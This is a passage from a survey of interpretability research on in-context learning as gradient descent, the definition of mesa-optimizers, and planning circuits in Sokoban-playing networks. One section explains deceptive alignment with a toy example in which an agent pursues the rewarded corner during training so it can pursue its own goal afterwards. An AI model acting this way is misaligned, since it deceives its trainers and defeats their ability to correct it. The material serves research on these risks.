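Distillation into a network of the same size sometimes improved performance in new environments, but the distilled network was as hard to interpret as the original. The language model's rules came with explanations in plain English and often worked well in new environments, but they needed a learning rate tuned separately for each environment. The language model also failed on an optimizer with 12 inputs. For a recurrent optimizer, its best rule was very similar to Adam, the rule it had started from. Each comparison used only one meta-training run, so some differences may be due to chance.

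Code written by a language model is an alternative to an existing neural rule rather than an explanation of it. The language model also needs a known algorithm as a starting point. Goldie and colleagues could not find a practical starting algorithm for Learned Policy Gradient because, like DiscoRL, it learns for itself what to predict.

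## Do pretrained language models learn from examples by gradient descent?

Researchers found something like gradient descent in networks trained almost entirely on regression problems or number sequences. Language models train on ordinary text and may learn from examples differently. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) separate two claims. The first is that a transformer's weights can be set to carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt, which the attention construction proves for linear regression. The second is that ordinary pretraining produces such weights, so that GPT or LLaMA learns from its prompt by gradient descent.

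The title of the paper that introduced the construction, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, suggests the second reading. An Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objected that the paper studied small models trained on toy problems, not models like GPT. In a comment on another post, *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, the paper's first author said the claim covered only the simple problems studied and mentioned looking for a way to test pretrained models.

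It also matters which model gradient descent is said to train. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that researchers have used the term for two very different kinds of training. In the regression work, the transformer fits a small linear model that exists only in its activations, and the gradient can be written in one line of algebra. The best-known claim about pretrained models is that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself a little further, using a gradient that passes through every layer of the network.

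### The case for implicit fine-tuning

This claim comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They start with a linear layer whose weights W₀ have changed by ΔW during gradient descent. Each training example contributes the product of its input xᵢ and an error signal eᵢ, so for a new input x the layer returns

(W₀ + ΔW) x = W₀ x + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ · x)

As in the construction for regression, the sum is linear attention, here with the errors as values. Dai and colleagues then apply the identity in reverse. Without softmax, the output of an attention head for a query q splits into a part from the question's own text and a part from the demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt):

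W_text q + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (W_text + ΔW) q, with ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of the demonstration tokens, so the demonstrations act as if they had changed the head's weights by ΔW. Dai and colleagues call the values meta-gradients.

But reversing the identity does not show that attention performs gradient descent. In the first equation, eᵢ is an error, so it shrinks to zero once the layer predicts the target correctly, but attention values need not do this. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), keys of 1 and 2 with values of 2 and 4 give ΔW = 10, which is a gradient step toward y = 2x apart from the step size. With the same keys, values of 7 and −3 give ΔW = 7 − 6 = 1, a weight change unrelated to fitting the examples. The algebra holds for any linear attention head, even one with random weights, so only experiments can show whether the values in a real model work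 like errors.

Dai and colleagues tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six text classification datasets, four of them for sentiment. They gave each model up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned it for one pass over the same demonstrations in the same order, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. They compared both results with the model's zero-shot behavior, meaning its behavior without demonstrations or fine-tuning.

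| Measure, averaged over six datasets | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity between attention within the question with a prompt and after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
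| Rank correlation between the two patterns of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

The first measure is high but hard to interpret, because the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% zero-shot, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations in the prompt. The demonstrations must therefore have corrected at least three quarters of the zero-shot errors. Any method that accurate would correct most of the answers that fine-tuning corrects. The other measures are above their baselines but far from 1.

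Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to modify attention, adding a running average of earlier values as a form of momentum. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six few-shot tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%, which they take as further support for their account. However, the running average also gives more weight to recent tokens, and they note that this was already known to help language models.

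### Similarity scores without any learning

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a problem with the second measure. Suppose the zero-shot attention output is a vector z of length 1, and we add two unrelated random vectors, r and r′, each of length √3. Unrelated vectors in a large space are almost at right angles, so z + r and z + r′ both have length 2. The two changes, r and r′, have a cosine similarity of 0. But Dai and colleagues scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting, which turns the first change into

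(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2

and the second into (r′ − z)/2. Both now contain −z/2, and their similarity is 1/4. That is higher than the 0.186 measured for this model. Random changes of a different size would give a different score, so the calculation doesn't prove that the original result was noise. But when Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

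They also ran the comparison on models with random weights. An untrained model has no learned algorithm, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture or the measure. In a third version, they kept the trained embeddings and layer normalization and left the rest untrained. The table gives averages over the five datasets with reported results for all three versions. The second row uses a corrected measure that compares changes in attention instead of the attention itself.

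| Similarity between prompting and fine-tuning | Trained model | Only embeddings and normalization trained | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference for attention outputs, which removes most of the support this measure gave to implicit fine-tuning. The result for attention itself is less clear, because the fully trained model scored higher on average but the untrained one was slightly ahead on two of the five datasets.

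A close match would have been surprising, because information flows differently in the two processes. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in fine-tuning, a layer's gradient also depends on all the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning without this mismatch. They got an early prediction from each layer by sending its output directly to the model's final output step, then updated the layer using only that prediction's error. Averaged over six datasets, the similarity of the changes rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention. They still consider these scores low, and they could not rule out that the increase came from side effects such as larger updates.

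### Sparsity, order and output in LLaMA

Shen and colleagues looked for gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One of their objections is that the construction uses query and key matrices that are almost entirely zeros, while LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. If the inputs and targets each have 4,096 dimensions, LLaMA's embedding size, each matrix in the construction has 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of its entries are zero.

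The mismatch counts against this exact construction, but not against gradient descent in general. If we rotate the space in which a network stores its vectors and adjust the weights to compensate, the network still performs the same computation, but its sparse matrices become dense. A model could also run the algorithm in a few attention heads, which would hardly affect an average over whole layers. The weights of GPT-J, another language model, kept changing during a stretch of training in which its in-context learning stayed about the same, but this isn't decisive either, because many different sets of weights can implement one algorithm.

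Their argument from order is stronger. If a prompt has exactly the same effect as some training algorithm, reordering the examples must change both results equally. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order doesn't matter. But the order of examples in a prompt is known to affect a language model's output, and Shen and colleagues confirmed this by giving LLaMA-7B eight news articles with topic labels in ten different orders. This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, whether on the whole model or on a smaller model inside it.

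It does not rule out online gradient descent, which takes a step after each example. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 2), which no single weight fits. With a step size of 0.2 and a starting weight of 0, full-batch descent moves to 0.6 in either order. Online descent gives:

- (1, 2) first: the weight moves to 0.4, then to 0.4 + 0.2 × (2 − 0.8) × 2 = 0.88.
- (2, 2) first: the weight moves to 0.8, then to 0.8 + 0.2 × (2 − 0.8) × 1 = 1.04.

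Deutch and colleagues make this reply and note that the fine-tuning in Dai and colleagues' comparison was already sequential. There is also a theoretical reason to expect online descent in language models, where each position can attend only to earlier ones. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), this restriction turns the attention construction into online gradient descent with a step size that does not shrink. Such a process is not guaranteed to converge, and the order of the examples can still matter no matter how many there are.

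Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA's order sensitivity with that of fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that in-context learning was much more sensitive. But the sensitivity of online descent depends heavily on the step size. In the example above, the two orders give weights that differ by 0.16, and with a step size of 0.02 they differ by only 0.0016. The experiment is evidence against online descent with the settings they tried, but online descent with larger steps, or on a small internal model, remains possible.

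The researchers also compared the ten next tokens LLaMA rated most likely after fine-tuning on a set of examples with the ten it rated most likely when the same examples were in the prompt. They fine-tuned it on one to eight examples for 200 passes, and in some runs changed only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer, where they guessed an internal model might be. The overlap between fine-tuning and prompting was consistently smaller than the overlap between two prompts with the examples in different orders.

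This is less convincing because most pairs of models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also had little overlap with each other. A low overlap with in-context learning therefore can't rule out gradient descent. Fine-tuning for 200 passes on a handful of examples is also very different from the single pass in the earlier study. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible internal models and conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

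### Any prompt can be written as a weight change

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derive an exact identity that needs neither linear attention nor a particular kind of prompt. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for a query alone, and a_C the output for the same query with a context before it. They look for a change ΔW that makes the MLP treat a as it would have treated a_C:

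(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

The smallest such change is

ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This matrix has rank 1, so it is the product of one column and one row. Suppose a = (1, 0), a_C = (1, 2), and W is the single row (3, 1). The MLP's first layer returns 3 without the context and 5 with it. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the changed weights, (5, 1), return 5 for a without the context. In a transformer with skip connections, the equivalent change also adds a vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs with the context matched those with the changed weights to about one part in a million.

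The identity proves that a context can always be replaced by a change to the MLP's weights that gives the same output for that query, but the model never computes this change. Dherin and colleagues point out that the identity also holds for untrained networks and when recurrent layers replace attention. It therefore can't show that training has produced an optimizer. The change also depends on the query, whereas gradient descent on a set of examples produces one new set of weights for all later queries.

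Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent with a different loss at each step. They acknowledge that this form follows from algebra alone. Suppose a weight W goes from 1 to 5 and then to −2. With a step size of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss −4W, and the second is a gradient step on the loss 7W. Any sequence of numbers can be described this way if we can choose a new loss at each step. Calling something an optimizer is informative only if the loss is fixed in advance, or at least has some connection to the task.

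Some of their experiments do examine what training produces, not just the algebra, but again only in networks trained on regression. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit weight changes pointed in similar directions to those from explicit fine-tuning and reduced the error similarly. When they fitted a single weight change to more queries with the same context, up to 100, it worked better on new queries.

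Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compared pretrained language models with a gradient method, using prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They proved that suitable attention weights can combine the answers in much the same way as REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention to an answer correlated strongly with its score, and the outputs shifted toward high-scoring answers. But a model that imitated the best examples would also attend to them more, so the correlation does not distinguish policy gradient from imitation.

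### Recognising a task the model already knows

Fine-tuning on a few examples often works badly. Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B classified news topics with 42% accuracy after training on 8 examples and 69% after training on 512. They suggest that when the examples are in the prompt, the model may recognise the task and rely on what it already knows. Some tasks require that knowledge. For example, a prompt with three English words and their French translations doesn't contain the French for a fourth, so the examples can only indicate that the task is translation.

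On this account, the model should contain some internal signal for the task, separate from any particular question. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such signals by intervening on attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt used the same procedure:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers in these prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
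3. Replace one head's output on a shuffled prompt with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Add up the averages of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

When Todd and colleagues added a function vector to the activations of a model that had seen no examples, the model carried out the task, even in ordinary text unlike the original prompts. The vectors often contained information about which kinds of answer are possible, but that information alone was not enough to reconstruct them. To some extent, adding vectors for simple tasks together produced a vector for a more complex one.

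A similar method, from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), takes the model's whole hidden state at the last token of the examples instead of adding up the outputs of selected heads. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a test for whether a task vector has formed: the model must do better with the vector than with no examples, and nearly as well as with the examples. Because the vector comes from a prompt with a different question, it cannot simply contain the answer.

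These experiments are causal and use pretrained models, so they are better evidence than similarity scores. They show that a compact summary of the task can be enough for the model to perform it, but not how the model computes that summary from the examples. Gradient descent could also produce such a summary. In linear regression, the fitted weights are a vector, and moving them from one prompt to another would transfer the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. The weights after one gradient step from zero are also a linear combination, in this case of the inputs (a constant times Σ yᵢxᵢ).

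The induction-head account overlaps with gradient descent in a similar way. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models can match approximately, so that given A\* B\* … A, where A\* resembles A, they predict something like B\*. In a classification prompt, this would mean finding examples similar to the question and favoring their labels. A single gradient step from zero weights behaves similarly, predicting a sum of the targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. The two accounts make clearly different predictions only when gradient descent takes further steps and begins to correct its own errors.

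### Which heads matter, and on what prompts

Olsson and colleagues had some evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning beyond the fact that both appear at the same time in training. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the jump in in-context learning shifted accordingly. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads may be more important during training than their small effect on few-shot accuracy in finished models suggests. In Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger. Many of them began as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head.

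Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help models develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform several functions at once, and their induction scores may fall as the other functions take up more of their attention. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a better test, which they leave for future work.

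Fully trained models still use induction heads for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on predicting artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. It also made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads suit such sequences, but translating a new word requires a different mechanism.

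Function vectors don't work equally well in all models. Yin and Steinhardt added them to prompts with shuffled answers. In most of the models they tested, this restored nearly all the accuracy lost by shuffling, but it didn't in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested newer models, including Qwen3 with up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion. In the Gemma models, function vectors never enabled the model to perform a task without examples. These models may represent tasks in a different form, or the vectors may have been built from the wrong attention heads or added in the wrong place.

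*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines how 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters handle unfamiliar tasks, using 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. As a prompt for a familiar task gained more examples, the model's hidden state moved toward the vector for that task. For prompts outside the familiar set, the hidden state stayed almost at right angles to all the known task vectors. This fits the idea that models retrieve familiar tasks and handle others differently, much like the small transformers that could either memorise or generalise. But the geometry doesn't show which algorithm a model uses when it has no familiar task to retrieve.

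Most of these tests use short, tidy prompts. The word tasks turn one word or phrase into another, and the classification tasks have at most five possible labels. Many real prompts contain instructions, documents or a conversation instead of labelled examples. In an experiment closer to these conditions, the researchers in the 2026 study gave an instruction-tuned model up to 128 statements from one of three personas and described its hidden state as a mixture of three persona vectors. The correct persona's share of the mixture rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. The researchers call this evidence qualitative because they had no ideal answer for comparison, but it suggests that task vectors may be relevant to more than question-and-answer examples.

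There is much less evidence that models use gradient descent on real prompts. Dai and colleagues' comparison covered only classification, and its main similarity scores did not distinguish trained models from untrained ones. Signals resembling temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B suggest that a pretrained model can compute quantities useful for learning, but researchers have not found the update itself.

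Numerical regression is a more promising test, because a model is unlikely to have memorised an arbitrary function. An informal blog post, *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, describes giving 25 examples of a nonlinear function to Llama 3 8B. On about half of the prompts, the model predicted the next value better than all the standard methods in the comparison, and on the rest it did about as well as nearest-neighbour methods, which average the targets of the most similar examples. Because nonlinear regression has no closed-form solution, the post suggests that the model optimizes internally, but nearest-neighbour methods can predict nonlinear functions without optimizing anything. Queries far outside the range of the examples would help distinguish the two explanations, because a fitted function can continue a trend there, while a nearest-neighbour average always stays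 within the range of the example targets.

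## Does running gradient descent internally make a network an optimizer?

Whether the regression transformers count as optimizers depends on the definition of "optimizer". Most of the debate starts from one by Hubinger and colleagues, under which a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the model is called a mesa-optimizer. The objective it optimizes is called the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective that training optimizes.

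The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for a way to do this. Only its designer did. We could say that the cap maximises a score that is 1 when it behaves exactly like a bottle cap and 0 otherwise, but that would tell us nothing new about it.

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term "mesa-optimizer" for models that optimize because it helps with some other task. This excludes networks like Andrychowicz and colleagues' LSTM, whose assigned task is optimization. Next-token predictors are therefore a better test case than networks trained directly on regression, where the training tasks already call for a fitting procedure.

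### The definition, clause by clause

The linear transformers easily meet the requirement that the process be internal. They carry out their updates within a forward pass, and researchers have read these updates from the weights.

It is less clear whether the network performs a search. The search space would be the possible weights W of the small linear model that the network fits to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training as a search through parameters, so several gradient steps on W should count too. The case is weaker for a single layer, because it goes straight from W = 0 to one answer. Its one gradient step is also just a matrix multiplication, as *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out.

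The network doesn't literally score anything either. After the first layer in the earlier example, the tokens contain the remaining errors, 1 and 2, but no part of the network computes the loss of 1.25. Gradient descent needs only the slope of the loss. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* includes a short program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². One line computes this objective, but no other line uses the result, so deleting that line would not change the answer.

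The last requirement, an explicitly represented objective, causes the most trouble. Consider the update

y ← y(1.5 − xy²/2)

For x = 4 and a starting value of 0.4, the rule gives 0.472 and then 0.498, approaching 1/√4 = 0.5. Repeating it in effect minimises |x − 1/y²|, but that expression appears nowhere in the rule. One suggested repair to the definition is to require only that people can work out the objective fairly easily by inspecting the mechanism, without running it. The linear transformers fail the definition as written but pass this weaker test, because their weights multiply errors by inputs, which is recognisably the gradient of squared error.

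### The exchange on the Alignment Forum

This last requirement became the center of a dispute in the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, an Alignment Forum post about the 2022 result. A user called davidad described the result as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The argument for this reading is that the network lowers a particular loss by gradient descent, much as training does, and nobody doubts that training is optimization.

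Another user, nostalgebraist, replied by distinguishing programs that can take the derivative of any function they receive from programs that compute a single fixed function that happens to be the derivative of something. The regression transformers are of the second kind. They carry out "gradient descent on squared error" as one indivisible operation, which cannot be applied to a different loss. Nostalgebraist considers it vacuous to call such a program an optimizer, because every program maximises a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

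The objection is right about a limit of these networks, but "vacuous" goes too far. Squared error on the prompt's examples is a simple objective that researchers wrote down in advance, and it predicts how the linear networks respond to new prompts, whereas the bottle cap's objective predicts nothing. The way the network measures error is fixed, but the prompt controls part of the objective, because examples of y = 2x lead toward W = 2 and examples of y = −3x toward W = −3.

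### A circuit with three losses

Nostalgebraist's criterion is retargetability, meaning that the objective can change while the rest of the machinery stays the same. Flint's essay treats it as a matter of degree. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make the robot carry a vase to a different place, while no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different spot in a valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells.

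The post's author agreed that the criterion made sense and responded with a test case in which a prompt could switch a circuit between gradient descent on three losses: squared error, absolute error and the largest single error. The author asked whether that would be enough, whether it would still be enough if only a parameter inside the network could make the switch, and how much of the circuit could change before it became a new circuit instead of a retargeted one. The author suspected that there might be no clear cutoff.

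Some datasets make the three losses easy to tell apart. Suppose every input is 1 and the targets are 0, 0 and 6, so the model must make the same prediction for every example. Squared error is smallest at the mean, 2, absolute error at the median, 0, and the largest error at 3, halfway between the extremes. Starting from a prediction of 1, gradient descent on absolute error lowers the prediction, while gradient descent on either of the other two raises it.

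Such a circuit would be retargetable among these three losses if it used most of the same machinery for all of them. Three complete circuits with a selector in front would be three fixed programs, and nostalgebraist's objection would apply to each. In linear attention, squared error and absolute error could plausibly share most of their machinery. The dot products and the weighted sum could stay the same, and only the step that turns an error into an attention value would differ, using the error itself for squared error and just its sign for absolute error. The largest-error loss would also need a step that compares examples. Ablating the parts thought to be shared would show whether all three abilities depend on them.

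In the nearest existing work, *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that transformers can approximate gradient descent on a broad class of smooth convex losses, though each set of weights has one loss built in. They also construct a transformer in which the context determines the loss, but only from two options. Six attention heads check whether every target is 0 or 1. If so, the network runs logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Otherwise it runs least squares.

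Another of their constructions fits several models, each with a different penalty on large weights, to some of the examples. It then essentially keeps the model that best predicts the rest. This matches Hubinger and colleagues' definition more literally than gradient descent does, because the network has all the candidates at once and computes a score for each.

The constructions show what transformers can do, but they don't show what training produces. Bai and colleagues trained a single transformer on regression problems with two noise levels, which call for different ridge penalties. It came close to the best possible predictions at both levels, and after 20 examples it did better than ridge regression with any one fixed penalty. The transformer therefore acts as if its objective depended on the prompt. But this evidence comes only from its outputs, and a network could produce similar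 ones by blending two fixed predictors.

Flint's essay also considers robustness, or how well a process recovers from interference. The √2 program still converges to √2 if someone overwrites its current estimate partway through. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction is less robust. In the earlier example, the prediction is 4.5 after two layers, and further layers would add 1.5 to reach the right answer, 6. If a researcher changed only the query's slot, lowering the prediction to 3.6, those layers would still add 1.5 and end at 5.1. They would correct the change only if the errors stored for the examples changed to match. Bai and colleagues' construction stores the current weights in every token and recomputes the gradient from the original data, so a change to those weights would gradually disappear.

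The missing ability, working out the objective from the prompt, may be the most important one for language models. Nostalgebraist notes that if real in-context learning involves this ability, the regression result can't explain it. A language model given "What is the capital of Germany?" could reasonably continue with the answer or with another quiz question, and earlier examples help settle which. In the regression prompts, the task was never in doubt.

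### Objectives about predictions and goals in the world

Another objection is that even if the networks optimize, this doesn't tell us much about dangerous AI. Many worries about optimizers involve instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can favor the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or power. This idea applies to objectives that rank actions by their consequences in the world, not to an objective that measures prediction error on a few examples.

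Someone replied in the same discussion that an optimizer does not have to seek power, since ordinary gradient descent doesn't and is the standard example of an optimizer. The same person agreed that the regression networks were not direct evidence of power-seeking. The result should mainly surprise people who thought neural networks could not learn to run any optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different objective. This requires more than running gradient descent internally. The model must have an objective that extends across weight updates, know roughly what training rewards, and expect the threat of modification to end. For example, suppose an agent wants to reach corner B, training rewards corner A, and there are two training episodes followed by three more after training. If the agent goes to B immediately,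 training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it can then reach B three times. A regression transformer would gain nothing by waiting like this, because it builds its objective from each prompt and keeps nothing once the prompt is finished.

A harmless mismatch between objectives can still occur. For example, von Oswald and colleagues' next-token predictors fitted false pairs when given ordinary regression examples, because their internal objective was right for the training data but partly wrong for the new format.

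Part of the confusion arises because the use of "mesa-optimizer" has changed. Von Oswald and colleagues call their mechanism a mesa-optimizer to emphasize that the network acquired it through training, and they present it as a toy model of the original idea. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives planning as its example of what a mesa-optimizer does. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, describes mesa-optimization as a process in which models come to pursue objectives that diverge from their training goals. Hubinger and colleagues treat divergence as a risk, not as part of the definition. The regression experiments are evidence of learned optimization in von Oswald and colleagues' sense, but they provide almost no evidence about divergent goals.

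### Should we expect a separate optimizer module?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favor models that search for themselves. In their toy model, training has a total optimization power of P to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. A model that can apply x units of its own in each situation costs f(x) to produce, so each situation receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

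If f(x) = x², for example, the best x is N/2, provided P is at least f(x). The best x would then be 5 for ten kinds of situation and 50 for a hundred. The paper acknowledges that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post, argues that even if this pressure exists, researchers shouldn't expect to find a distinct search module. Its main analogy is a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for elaborate search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis. On this view, a network similarly contains a messy collection of shortcuts that approximate parts of optimization procedures.

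The main reason is that clean search algorithms repeat the same operation many times, but a standard transformer runs each layer only once per token. It would need a separate copy of the operation in every layer, and its depth would limit the number of steps. Heuristics may make better use of the same capacity. The post also notes that AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go very well without its hand-written tree search, though this could mean either that the network has good heuristics or that it simulates moves internally.

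The post makes falsifiable predictions. A network trained on the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack under a weight limit, should not rediscover the standard step-by-step solution. GPT-3 should use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. A commenter expected the opposite for small knapsack problems, where a network might have enough layers to run the standard solution. The authors replied that such a finding would considerably change their view.

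The linear transformers are evidence against the claim that repeating an operation is too wasteful for training to find. In Lutz and colleagues' networks, one attention head per layer applied the same short rule repeatedly. But those networks did nothing else, so their optimizer was the whole network, not a module inside it. This is compatible with Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which applies to the whole network rather than to a subsystem or agent within it. The argument from limited depth is also weaker when a model writes out its reasoning, because each new token gives it another pass through the same layers.

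People use "internal optimization" for at least four different processes, and each would need different evidence:

| Process | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a fixed loss | Linear regression transformers | Editing an intermediate fit changes the next update as the gradient of that loss predicts |
| Descent on a loss inferred from context | The hypothetical three-loss circuit | For targets 0, 0 and 6, the context switches the answer between 2, 0 and 3, and all three depend on shared machinery |
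| Search over plans | Tree search in a chess program | The activations contain several candidate plans and their predicted outcomes, and editing an outcome changes the choice |
| Pursuit of goals across situations | A hypothetical maze agent that seeks red objects | The same internal objective guides choices in unfamiliar settings, and editing it redirects behavior in all of them |

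## Have search and planning been found inside trained networks?

The best evidence of search inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the level unsolvable, and playing well requires looking ahead.

Two studies examined DRCs, a type of recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC has three layers, each storing 32 grids of numbers, called channels, that line up with the board. Before every move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. Training is model-free, meaning the network learns from rewards alone and has no built-in planner or simulator of the game. Yet it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move, which suggests that it uses the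 extra computation to plan.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that a DRC would store its plan square by square, and trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

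- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

In both cases the answer is up, down, left, right or never, and it depends on what the agent does later in the level. A probe given only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square predicted both answers far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the surrounding squares made little difference, so the network stores this information at the square it concerns. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

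These routes develop over several ticks, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places at once. In some levels, the network first forms an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one that works. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behavior became steadily more accurate. An iterative search would produce this improvement, but so would any network that settles on a decision gradually. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from individual examples.

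The causal evidence is stronger. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activations using directions that the probes had learned, adding the direction for "never" on the short route and the direction for the first move at the start of the long route. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. In levels where the routes were for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 31% of the box levels, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes make the agent avoid it. The probe directions worked much more often, so the stored plan guides the agent's moves.

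### How the network builds and revises its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of another DRC. The plan can be read directly from single channels, without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They call these path channels and count 59 among the network's 96 channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead, so the network can store two plans for the same square, such as when one box has to cross it going right and another has to cross it later going down.

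To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute those channels from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The network builds its plans with convolution kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that calculates a new value for each square from the old values around it, and the network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board. Together, the kernels carry out four operations:

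1. Start a route. Kernels that read the board activate path channels beside boxes and targets.
2. Extend it. Forward kernels copy a value one square along in the direction of the push, which lengthens a route from a box. Backward kernels copy it the opposite way, which lengthens a route from a target. Other kernels turn corners by copying a value into the channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.
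3. Prune it. Walls produce negative values, which stop the route. The same extension kernels then carry the negative values back along the route and erase it.
4. Choose between routes. When short-term channels for different directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and a target is on square 5. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealized version of the mechanism, the "box right" channel first becomes active at squares 1 and 4. The forward kernel then activates square 2 and the backward kernel activates square 3, which completes the route. If square 3 is a wall, it gets a negative value instead. The backward kernel copies this value to square 2 and then to square 1, so the route disappears and one around the wall can replace it.

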